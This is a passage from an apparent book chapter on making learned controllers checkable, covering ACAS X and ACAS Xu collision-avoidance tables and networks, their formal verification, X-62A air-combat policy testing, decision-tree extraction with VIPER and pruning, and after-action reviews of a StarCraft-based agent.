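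Engineers write two things to produce the ACAS X table. One is a model of how aircraft move, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each piece of advice. The other is a list of costs. A near mid-air collision has a large cost and an alert has a small one, with further costs for reversing the advice or demanding a steeper climb. A program then calculates the average total cost of giving advice a in state s:

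Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and the last term is the cost of the best advice a′ available there. The method, dynamic programming, starts at the moment of the potential collision, where the costs are known, and works back one step at a time.

Take a toy version with invented numbers, in which altitude comes in blocks, a collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 1. Without an alert, the aircraft stays in its block 80% of the time and drifts up or down one block 10% of the time each. After a "climb" alert, it rises one block 80% of the time, two blocks 10% of the time, and not at all in the remaining 10%. One step before the potential collision, the costs are:

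| Position relative to the other aircraft | No alert | Climb | Best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same altitude | 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 | 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101 | Climb |
| One block above | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 | 1 | Climb |
| Two blocks above | 0 | 1 | No alert |

Two steps before, the program reuses the best costs from this column. At the same altitude, "climb" now has a cost of 1 + 0.1 × 101 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 11.9, much less than 101, because an aircraft that fails to climb gets a second chance.

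Anyone can look up the 11.9, but it summarizes every path the two aircraft might take from there. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the real problem has more possible paths than there are particles in the universe, though a desktop computer could fill the 2012 table in about ten minutes. In flight, the sensors give only an estimate of the state, so ACAS X averages the scores of several entries and may give advice that no single entry explains. To find the reason for a piece of advice, engineers look at the model and the costs, which are far shorter than the table.

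### Reading one plot

Engineers inspect the table with a two-dimensional plot, coloured by the best action at each point. Kochenderfer and colleagues show one from a simplified model in which an aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet per minute towards the altitude of another in level flight. The horizontal axis is the time to a potential collision and the vertical axis is the difference in altitude.

At 20 seconds and 200 feet below, the plot shows an advisory to descend, although the aircraft is already rising at 25 feet per second. Descending leaves more room between the two aircraft. If the aircraft kept rising, it would pass 300 feet above the other one. The model includes a 5-second delay before the pilot responds, which brings the aircraft to 75 feet below. Descending at 1,500 feet per minute for the other 15 seconds would then take it to 450 feet below, ignoring the time it needs to change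 direction.

If the aircraft is only 50 feet below with 10 seconds left, then by the same arithmetic, climbing is better, because it would leave 200 feet between them instead of 50. The plot does have a region where the aircraft should climb even though it is below the other one, because it has too little time to pass underneath.

A second plot, with both aircraft level, has no alerts in the last 5 seconds. The simplified model assumes that every pilot takes exactly 5 seconds to respond, so a later alert could not help. Real pilots are sometimes quicker, and the full ACAS X model allows for a range of response times. The plot also has a notch where the system delays its alert when the two aircraft are at almost the same altitude. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. By waiting, the system gets a clearer indication of which aircraft will end up higher, so it is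 less likely to have to reverse its advice.

### Simulated and recorded encounters

A plot shows the advice at one moment, but not what happens when aircraft follow it for a minute. To find out, Kochenderfer and colleagues replayed radar recordings of over 100,000 real encounters with the new table in place of TCAS. They also generated encounters from a statistical model of US airspace, because the recordings contain too few near collisions to measure the risk. Every recorded encounter had set off a TCAS alert, so the recordings could show which alerts ACAS X would avoid, but not where it would add new ones.

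Compared with TCAS, ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40%. On approaches to parallel runways, however, it gave over a third more alerts than TCAS. The researchers traced the extra alerts to the model's omission of parallel approaches, which nobody could have found by looking at entries in the table.

### From 600 million numbers to 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can advise turns. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table of turn advice with seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The advice is either "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

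The table has 120 million states and five scores for each, or 600 million numbers. Reading one number per second nonstop would take 19 years. Plots help only to a limited extent, because each one holds five of the seven inputs fixed. The time input has nine values and the previous advice has five. Even with only ten values each for the intruder's heading and the two speeds, covering every combination would take 9 × 5 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 45,000 plots.

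At over 2 GB, the table was also too large for older certified aircraft computers, which needed something below about 120 MB. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a 2.4 MB neural network to imitate its scores. The network gave the same advice as the table in 98% of states, but only 90–94% of the time when the table advised a turn.

Although the network sometimes disagreed with the table, it had fewer near collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters (1.27 per 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table). Julian and colleagues think this is because the network's output varies smoothly between states, while the table's jumps from one grid point to the next.

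But the network took 50 times as long to calculate its advice, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. In simulation, these reversed their advice too often. Plots of the table and the networks matched well, so the cause was hard to see until the researchers also plotted the advice after adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the scores in flight. One adjustment makes the system less likely to end a strong turn too early. It enlarged the strong-turn region in the table's plot but had less effect on the networks. Training had exaggerated the gap between their scores for the best and second-best advice, so a small adjustment no longer changed the choice. Retraining with the adjustments included cut reversals from 4.4% to 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

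### How a program proves something about a network

Simulations and plots only sample the states, so a network could still give bad advice between the samples. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked whole regions of states at once. They tested an early prototype of the 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 intermediate units that, like those in the patrol robot's network, replace negative results with zero.

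The method looks for an input that breaks a desired property. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property. Imagine a patrol robot with a single unit, h = max(0, 20 − b), where b is the battery percentage. The score for charging is h, the score for patrolling is always 5, and the higher score wins. The property to prove is that the robot charges whenever b is 10 or less. A violation would need b ≤ 10 and h ≤ 5, and there are two cases:

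- If the unit is on, h = 20 − b, which is at least 10. This contradicts h ≤ 5.
- If the unit is off, b is at least 20. This contradicts b ≤ 10.

No violation is possible, so the property holds for every battery level, including those nobody has tested.

With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying them all by splitting a unit into two cases only when it keeps getting in the way of a solution. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the rest often followed. These are six of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked:

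| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
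| Intruder over 12,000 feet away and well to one side or behind: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

When Reluplex finds a violation, people have to decide whether the network or the property is wrong. In the 35 networks, the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property was wrong, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The other violated property revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the table, which simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

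### What one proof covers

The third property in the table concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. As a formula, it is:

```
1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800  ∧  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06  ∧  ψ ≥ 3.10
  ∧  v_own ≥ 980  ∧  v_int ≥ 960
     ⟹  score(clear of conflict) is not the lowest
```

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the intruder's direction and ψ is its heading, both in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading, and the speeds are in feet per second. These networks advise the action with the lowest score, so the formula means that the network always advises a turn.

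The proof covers every combination of values in this region, which no number of simulations could do. But the region makes up only about one 40-millionth of the volume of the networks' input range. The property also allows a turn in either direction, so a network that turned the wrong way would still satisfy it.

The property's biggest limitation is that the advice comes too late. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at 1,800 feet they are less than a second apart. If they are at the same altitude, even a strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways before they met. The property is a sensible check for a glaring error, but a network could satisfy it without ever preventing a collision.

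The proof also assumes the sensor readings are correct. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their program uses rounded arithmetic and so does not strictly guarantee its results.

### Near collisions despite perfect sensors

Checking whether the advice prevents collisions requires modeling how the aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the prototype networks. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so each network had a finite list of inputs. They then worked backwards, a second at a time, from near collisions in which the aircraft were at the same altitude and within 500 feet of each other, to see whether the networks' advice could have led there. When it could, they replayed the encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

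Bak and Tran gave the networks an easy task, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. Their search still found near collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back in. In another, the advice flipped from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle giving its direction jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

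Random testing would probably have missed some of these cases. When Bak and Tran ran simulations under the same assumptions, batches of 1.5 million produced an average of 17 near collisions if the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 if their vertical separation was changing. At the lower rate, a tester would need about 21 million simulations to expect one near collision.

They did prove that near collisions are impossible if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version that rounds its inputs. They suggest such a version could be attractive for certification because it behaves like a large lookup table. The failures were found in an early prototype and do not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

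### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Checks that took Reluplex days are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of the 13 tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the competition's six-hour limit for the whole set, proving 139 properties and finding violations of the other 47. A language model wrote the code for one of the three, Vibecheck.

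Larger networks are still difficult to check. On a set of image-recognition networks, the best tool solved 80% of the checks. Defining what such a network should do is also much harder. ACAS Xu's inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "intruder straight ahead" as a range of angles. There is no known way to write "pedestrian ahead" as a range of pixel values. Checks on image networks therefore usually test whether small changes to a picture alter the answer, which gives little information about whether the answer was right.

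The checking tools make mistakes too. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the overall winner, although an unfinished tool accounted for most of these errors. Some violations are so close to the boundary that they appear or disappear depending on how a computer rounds its calculations. A long-term goal of the competition is to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

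Other researchers estimate how often a property fails. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation in ACAS Xu networks. These bounds are more useful than a plain "violated" result when engineers have to decide whether a fault is common enough to matter, as long as the assumed distribution of encounters is realistic.

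None of these methods explains how a network reaches its advice. *Prophecy* (2025) tries to, by extracting rules for each piece of advice from an ACAS Xu network. But the rules are conditions on the values of units in an intermediate layer, not on distances or headings, so a pilot could not use them to predict the next turn the network would advise.

### Learned policies in the X-62A

Unlike an ACAS Xu network, the air-combat policies that have flown the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, have no table of correct moves to check them against. They were trained in simulation and are part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In earlier trials, simulated F-16s flown by such policies beat human pilots five times out of five, but Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the policies had not yet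 been trained to follow safety guidelines. Their wins were therefore no evidence that they would stay within safety limits.

The first flights, in December 2022, used simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DefenseScoop (2024) reported 21 test flights up to September 2023, including close-range combat against a human-piloted F-16. According to I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, three companies and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the policies.

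The main public evidence on safety is about the people and equipment around the policy. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the military had historically prohibited machine learning in flight because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The X-62A carries safety pilots who can disconnect the policy, but they never had to during the dogfights. FlightGlobal reports that a safety pilot is always on board when the aircraft flies itself, and that there were two for the combat trials. The aircraft also has a "safety trip" system, and the Air Force Research Laboratory says its design lets engineers update a policy and fly it again within hours.

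This is good evidence for the override but weaker evidence for the policies. Even if all 21 flights had passed without an intervention, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The policies came from four developers, who could change them between flights, so any one version probably made far fewer than 21 flights. ACAS Xu's networks still had faults after millions of simulated encounters.

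Much less is public about the policies themselves. The announcements describe the developers, the opponents and the safety arrangements, but outsiders can't reconstruct the inputs or the exact flight limits from them. Without the inputs and the network, outsiders can't plot the policy or state a property to prove.

### Explaining simulated air-combat agents

One way to explain an aircraft's policy might be to divide it into parts that people can name. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent for simulated combat that switches between several networks, each specialised for a different aspect of a fight. A display could show which network is active, much as ABOD3 lights up one of R5's drives. It would not show what caused a switch, because another learned policy chooses the network, whereas R5's drives have written triggers.

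*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) presents a heatmap of the average reward over 1,000 simulated episodes for each action the agent chose and each action that could have replaced it. For example, "decelerate" usually earned less. The heatmap helps an engineer see what the reward encourages, and could expose a reward that favours something dangerous. It doesn't explain a particular turn, because the average combines episodes in which slowing down was a mistake with any in which it would have saved the aircraft.

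People can also recognise tactics by watching. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) reports that its agent used a "yo-yo", a manoeuvre that pilots know, to adjust its rate of turn. A human pilot would find that label useful, but might also assume that the agent uses the manoeuvre for the same reasons and in the same situations as a person would. To test this, researchers could change one input at a time, such as the opponent's speed, and see when the agent stops using the yo-yo.

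A safety pilot can disconnect the policy without any of these explanations. But the flights also help prepare for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed ones. The Air Force expects to field more than a thousand of them in the next decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. With nobody on board to take over, a remote operator or software will have to enforce the limits. The software could be a short coded policy, such as "below the minimum altitude, level the wings and climb", which people can read and test even if they can't explain the network it overrides.

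## Turning a neural network controller into a decision tree

A short coded rule can keep a network within limits, but the network still chooses what the robot does the rest of the time. Engineers can instead replace the network with a decision tree that does the same job. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, a method for building such trees, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They wanted trees mainly because a program can check them quickly, but their results also show how large a readable copy of a network has to be.

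### How VIPER trains a tree

Fitting a tree to a recording of the network at work is the obvious approach, but it often fails because the tree's small mistakes lead to states that the network rarely or never visited. For example, a network that balances a pole well rarely lets it tilt far. A tree that balances it slightly worse will soon let it tilt badly, and the recording has few examples of how to recover.

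VIPER avoids this by letting the tree take control and recording what the network would have done instead:

1. The network controls the robot for a few runs, and VIPER records each state and the network's action.
2. VIPER draws a training sample from all the records so far, picking a state more often if a mistake there would be costly.
3. A standard program fits a decision tree to the sample.
4. The tree controls the robot for a few runs. For every state it reaches, VIPER records the action the network would have taken.
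5. VIPER adds these records to the old ones and returns to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in testing. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten games each.

Without the weighting in step 2, this is an older method called DAgger. In tests by Kohler and colleagues on standard control tasks and simulated robots, policies trained with DAgger earned more reward than those trained with plain recording.

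### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

The weight of a state s is:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the robot takes action a now and follows the network afterwards. V(s) is the total if it follows the network from the start. The weight is therefore what the robot would lose by taking the worst possible action. (In the ACAS X table, Q was a cost, so the lowest value marked the best action. Here it marks the worst.)

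Take the patrol robot's quiet night, with 1,000 recorded moments and invented rewards:

| Situation | Moments | V | Lowest Q | Weight | Share of records | Expected share of training sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle clear | 940 | 100 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 94% | 44% |
| Battery low | 40 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 4% | 19% |
| Person detected | 15 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 1.5% | 14% |
| Obstacle close | 5 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 0.5% | 23% |

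A tree that never brakes matches 99.5% of the records but only 77% of the training sample, so the program that fits the tree is now more likely to include a test for obstacles.

The weight is based on the worst possible mistake, even if the tree would make a milder one. For example, confusing "stop" with "alert" in front of an obstacle does little harm, because both halt the robot. The rewards are also the network's estimates, so if these understate a danger, the tree will get few examples of it. Some networks output only a probability for each action. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability as Q, which reflects how likely the network is to choose an action and only indirectly indicates how harmful a mistake would be.

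Bastani and colleagues use a simple puzzle to show why agreement with the best policy is a poor target on its own. In effect, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor with a side door near the left end that leads to a prize and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The best policy is to go left and take the door. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy almost everywhere but misses the door and earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns almost as much as the best policy.

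### From 3 nodes to 9,757

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for four tasks. Each node is either a yes-or-no test or a leaf that specifies an action, so a tree with n nodes has (n + 1)/2 leaves.

| Task | Inputs | Nodes | Leaves | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: keep a pole upright on a moving cart | 4 | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong: keep a ball in play with a paddle | 5 | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
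| Atari Pong: beat an opponent | 7 | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah: make a simulated robot run | 17 | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The cart-pole tree has a single test that decides which of two opposite pushes to make, so anyone can memorise it. The Atari Pong tree has 384 tests but is at most 16 levels deep. A person who needs five seconds per test can trace any decision within 80 seconds and read the whole tree in 32 minutes. At the same pace, tracing a decision in the half-cheetah tree takes about a minute if the tree is well balanced, but reading all 4,878 tests would take almost seven hours, and the reader would have forgotten most of the early branches by the end.

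The Atari Pong tree's task was also easier than its network's. The network took the screen image as input, while the tree took seven numbers that other software had already extracted, such as the ball's position and speed. On a real robot, that software might well be another neural network, as hard to inspect as the patrol robot's person detector.

The weighting made the trees much smaller. This table gives the smallest Atari Pong tree that reached each score, where 0 means an even game and 21 means winning every point:

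| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Raising the game score from 20 to 21 made the VIPER tree six times larger. Most people would accept the smaller tree and lose an occasional point in a game, but on a robot the extra branches might prevent a rare collision.

### A fault that the network did not share

In toy Pong, the ball bounces off three walls and the player's paddle guards the fourth side. The 31-node tree kept the ball in play for the full 250 steps in all 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then used a program to search for any starting position from which the tree could lose, and found one. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it.

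The network did not have this fault. Bastani and colleagues note that it may have had others, but they had no way of knowing.

They could fix the failure either by adding a test at the top of the tree that catches the problem states and chooses a safer action, or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, the program proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, provided the ball stays above a minimum speed.

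If the tree runs the robot, this is a success, because engineers found and fixed a fault that testing had missed. But if the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the fault is a false alarm and the proof doesn't apply to the network. An investigator who finds a suspicious branch should therefore check what the network does in the same state. The opposite error, in which the tree is safe in a state where the network is not, is more dangerous.

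### When agreement and performance come apart

A surrogate's fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the original, is a poor guide to how well it performs. In Qian and Zhao's experiments with video games, one tree agreed with its network only 54.7% of the time but scored higher than the network. Another kind of surrogate agreed 82.9% of the time but played badly.

*ReShap* reports a similar result for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Two surrogates imitated the same network:

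| Surrogate | Agreement with the network | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression (one weighted sum per action) | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The researchers trained both on states the network had visited, without VIPER's step of letting the surrogate take control. This may be why the tree did so badly, since it would have had few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

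*ReShap* treats reward as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for choosing a surrogate to replace the original controller. But a surrogate that gets twice the original's reward is suspect as an explanation of it, because it must be doing something important differently.

Perfect fidelity can also be uninformative. One of the networks in *ReShap* chose the same action at all 173,506 recorded moments of Ms. Pac-Man, so the tree extracted from it has a single leaf, "always action 8", and agrees with every record. A reader can see immediately from this tree that the training had gone wrong, but can learn little else from it.

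### Forty thousand small policies

Testing every policy on people would be slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that a computer could make instead. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks on 16 tasks. The policies were linear formulas, very small neural networks, decision trees, and trees whose tests combine several inputs.

The researchers measured how long a computer took to choose one action under each policy, as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision. They also measured each program's size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. Before taking these measurements, they had to rewrite the policies as plain Python that spells out every calculation, because otherwise policies of the same kind got almost the same result regardless of size.

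Trees did better than networks on time, but small networks could do better on size. This fits Lipton's point that a compact network can be easier to take in than a deep tree. Both measurements are crude proxies for how easily a person can understand a policy. A computer multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, but most people can compare them at a glance and need paper to multiply them. Renaming an input from "speed" to "Feature_12" would make the policy much harder to understand but would barely affect either measurement.

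Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict these measurements from facts about the task. The number of inputs was the most important predictor, and accounted for 81% of the total importance for time and 36% for size. This suggests that the number of inputs matters, but every task with more than 24 inputs was an Atari game, and those games also differ from the other tasks in many other ways.

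None of the small policies, including the neural networks, solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs and 18 actions. A larger policy or more training might have worked. Only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games, so there is least evidence about the tasks with the most inputs.

A small network gave the best balance of reward and readability on LunarLander, which has eight inputs, while a tree did on Pong, which has 20, so having fewer inputs did not always favour trees.

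### Three results for the same running robot

Kohler and colleagues report that some fairly readable policies can solve half-cheetah, while VIPER needed a tree with 4,879 leaves. The gap comes largely from different standards of success. Kohler and colleagues counted the task as solved at 3,000 points and limited their trees to a nominal 128 nodes. VIPER's tree had no such limit and came close to matching a network that scored 4,189.

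Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, provide a third result, with a much better network:

| | Tree size | Tree's score | Network's score | Tree as share of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | 4,879 leaves | 4,014 | 4,189 | 96% |
| Ringer and Tokic | Up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 | 56% |

Ringer and Tokic's tree is about a fifth of the size of VIPER's and scores higher, but it falls much further short of the network it was made from. Scores from different versions of the simulator may not be exactly comparable, but the gap between the two networks' scores is large. VIPER's 96% is therefore partly due to its network being easy to match. To judge a claim that a small tree can control a robot, a reader needs to know the required score, the tree's size and how good the original network was.

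### Pruning and editing

Ringer and Tokic start with a large tree and shrink it. Their simplest step merges two neighbouring leaves that lead to the same action, without changing the robot's behaviour. Other methods limit the tree's depth, or replace a branch with a single leaf when nearly all of its training examples have the same action.

Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node and removes the least visited ones in batches. After each cut, a program runs the smaller tree and measures its reward. If the reward has fallen too far, the program rejects the cut, splits the batch in half and tries again. It records every accepted cut, so an overseer can look up when a branch was removed and how that affected the reward.

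The full tree, with 1,024 leaves, averaged 236.5 points on a version of LunarLander. The average fell to 163.5 at 126 leaves, then rose to 206.4 at 32, just above the 200 points that count as solving the task. Unlike the full tree, a tree with 32 leaves fits on a page. Individual runs varied widely, so some of the differences between these averages may be chance.

Removing the least visited nodes is risky in a safety-critical robot. The patrol robot used its branch for close obstacles at only 5 of the 1,000 moments, so that branch would be an early candidate for removal. Ringer and Tokic check the reward after each cut because they know that some rarely visited nodes are crucial. But the check can protect a branch only if the test runs include the situation that branch handles. If no test run has an intruder appearing while the battery is low, the program could delete the branch for that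 case without changing the reward. VIPER, by contrast, gives extra weight to rare states where a mistake would greatly reduce the reward.

Ringer and Tokic's trees are Python programs, so people can edit them as well as prune them. If the patrol robot's tree had the same intruder fault as its ranked rules, an engineer could fix it by adding a test at the top:

```
if person_detected and battery < 20:
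    alert
else:
    (original tree)
```

This changes what the robot does only when a person is present and the battery is low. Retraining a network to fix the same fault could also change its behaviour elsewhere. The repair to the toy Pong tree worked the same way. Fixing a fault lower in the tree would mean finding every leaf that the problem states can reach, and a tree with 385 leaves might have dozens of them. But each new test at the top takes priority over the earlier ones, so after ten repairs a reader has to work through an ordered list of tests before reaching the tree.

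### Testing the trees on people

Researchers have often assumed that decision trees are readable. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that one earlier method for building tree policies came with no human experiments. The user studies that Kohler and colleagues cite found trees easier to understand than equations, but those studies were about models that classify data rather than control a system.

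Qian and Zhao tested 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produced the networks. *ReShap* describes a similar test with 50 people. In both, participants looked at a tree for Ms. Pac-Man and answered four questions about which action it would choose. One of the questions in *ReShap* gives these values:

- Feature 2 = 6187.522
- Feature 4 = 765.015
- Feature 12 = 6892.513

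Qian and Zhao's tree first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14173.283, then whether feature 4 is at most 2304.729, then whether feature 2 is at most 6694.608. All three conditions hold, so the tree selects action 7. The tree printed in *ReShap* starts with features 13, 7 and 11 instead, so the paper's conditions seem to come from the earlier tree.

Neither paper's discussion gives the percentage of correct answers, and *ReShap* shows the responses only as a chart for each question. Even a perfect score would show little more than that people can compare numbers. The questions also covered only single decisions, so nobody had to judge whether the tree would ever steer into a ghost, a task closer to the one people found so hard in the capture-the-flag experiments.

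A test with a comparison would be more informative. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants predicted a cart-pole policy's choices from a tree, a list of rules or a simple network. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a study in which people made predictions in two phases and rated their confidence in each one. The study added the confidence rating to a person's score if the prediction was correct and subtracted it if not. It then calculated the final score by subtracting the first phase's score from the second's. This design measures improvement and penalises confident mistakes.

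Meaningful inputs would also help, because they let people explain a tree part by part, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes. For example, one branch of the LunarLander tree in *ReShap* amounts to "if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its rotation speed is at most 0.02, fire the main engine". An engineer could discuss whether that is sensible without reading the rest of the tree. But *ReShap* prints only the top three levels, and the reported scores are for the full tree. Lower levels may split this case again and fire a side engine in part of it.

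## Reviewing a learned agent's recorded decisions step by step

Overseers can also leave a network in control and review a recording of its decisions one at a time. The US Army has reviewed soldiers' decisions this way since the mid-1970s in after-action reviews, a method that hospitals and fire services have since adopted. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), from Oregon State University, adapts the method for learned agents, which are programs that act on a learned policy.

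In the Army's version, a leader collects data on a training exercise, then brings the unit together to go over the rules, the training objectives and the commander's intent. They establish what happened, discuss why it happened and how to improve, and agree on a plan for future training. Dodge and colleagues cite an analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall.

Their version is for one reviewer, with a facilitator who runs the session:

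1. The facilitator explains the task and how the review works.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The reviewer says what should happen next.
4. The reviewer watches the replay and describes what actually happened.
5. The reviewer says why it happened, notes anything good, bad or interesting, and then sees a diagram of the agent's calculations.
6. The reviewer says what should change, and whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them.
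7. After the last decision, the reviewer sums up what went well, what went badly and what to do differently.

Steps 3 to 6 form an inner loop that the reviewer repeats for each decision or short run of decisions. Because reviewers commit to an answer in step 3, they can't convince themselves afterwards that they saw the result coming. Step 5 differs most from the Army's version. A network can't explain a decision the way a soldier can, so the reviewer has to work out the reason from the replay and the diagram.

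### An agent that looks two rounds ahead

The researchers tested the method on an agent that plays Tug of War, a game they built inside the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. Two players each defend a base in a top lane and another in a bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, each player can spend money on buildings in one of the lanes, and each building produces one soldier per round. The three types of soldier are each strong against one of the others. Soldiers march and fight automatically. A player wins by destroying either enemy base, and if all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

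The agent uses three learned functions. One ranks the possible purchases, another predicts the state of the game a round later, and the last estimates the chance of winning from a given state. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the agent considers its 20 top-ranked purchases and 10 enemy replies to each, then 5 further purchases and 3 replies to each of those. That makes 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 possible futures, each looking one minute ahead. The agent rates a purchase by the most damaging reply, so a purchase that gives a 90% chance of winning against one reply and 40% against another is rated at 40%.

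Reviewers watched a replay that showed the soldiers, the money and the health of each base. At certain decisions it paused, and they could open the search tree. Each path through the tree is a possible future that starts at the current state, followed by both players' purchases and the predicted next state, and continues in this way to an estimated chance of winning.

### A prediction that a reviewer can prove wrong

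Suppose the enemy has just put up its first building for "immortals", the most expensive soldiers. The building produces one immortal per round, so there can be at most one in the next round, but the tree shows two. A reviewer who counts the buildings can tell that this prediction is false without waiting for the next round or knowing anything about neural networks. The error may also affect the agent's choice, because the estimated chance of winning at the end of that path depends in part on the impossible second immortal.

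This kind of check requires an agent that predicts future states. Dodge and colleagues gave some of their 22 participants the full tree and others only its first layer, which lists the purchases and their estimated values, roughly what a network without a search could provide. The group with only the first layer reported four flaws, all disagreements about strategy, such as why the agent had not spent its money. The group with the full tree reported nine, including false predictions. These numbers are small, and about half of the participants in both groups never opened more of the tree than was on the screen at the start.

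Reviewers can give a sensible explanation for an agent's decision that is still wrong. In an earlier study with 11 people, several were certain that the agent had a long-term plan, such as destroying the enemy's bottom base. The agent looks only two rounds ahead, so the tree could not have shown them such a plan.

### Does the structure help?

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, ran a controlled experiment with 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken an AI course. All participants predicted the agent's next move, watched the same replay and looked for faults in the same trees at two decisions. One group followed a structured process in which they also had to say why things had happened and what should change, both for the decision and for each fault. They had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and could label the faults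 they found. The other group could explore the tree in any order.

The trees contained ten known faults. All had occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated nine because people in pilot sessions could rarely find the subtle ones. Participants earned one point for locating a fault and one for describing it. Recall is the share of the 20 possible points that a participant earned. Precision is the participant's points divided by the most that their reports could have earned.

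| | Structured review | Free review |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 32 |
| Reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

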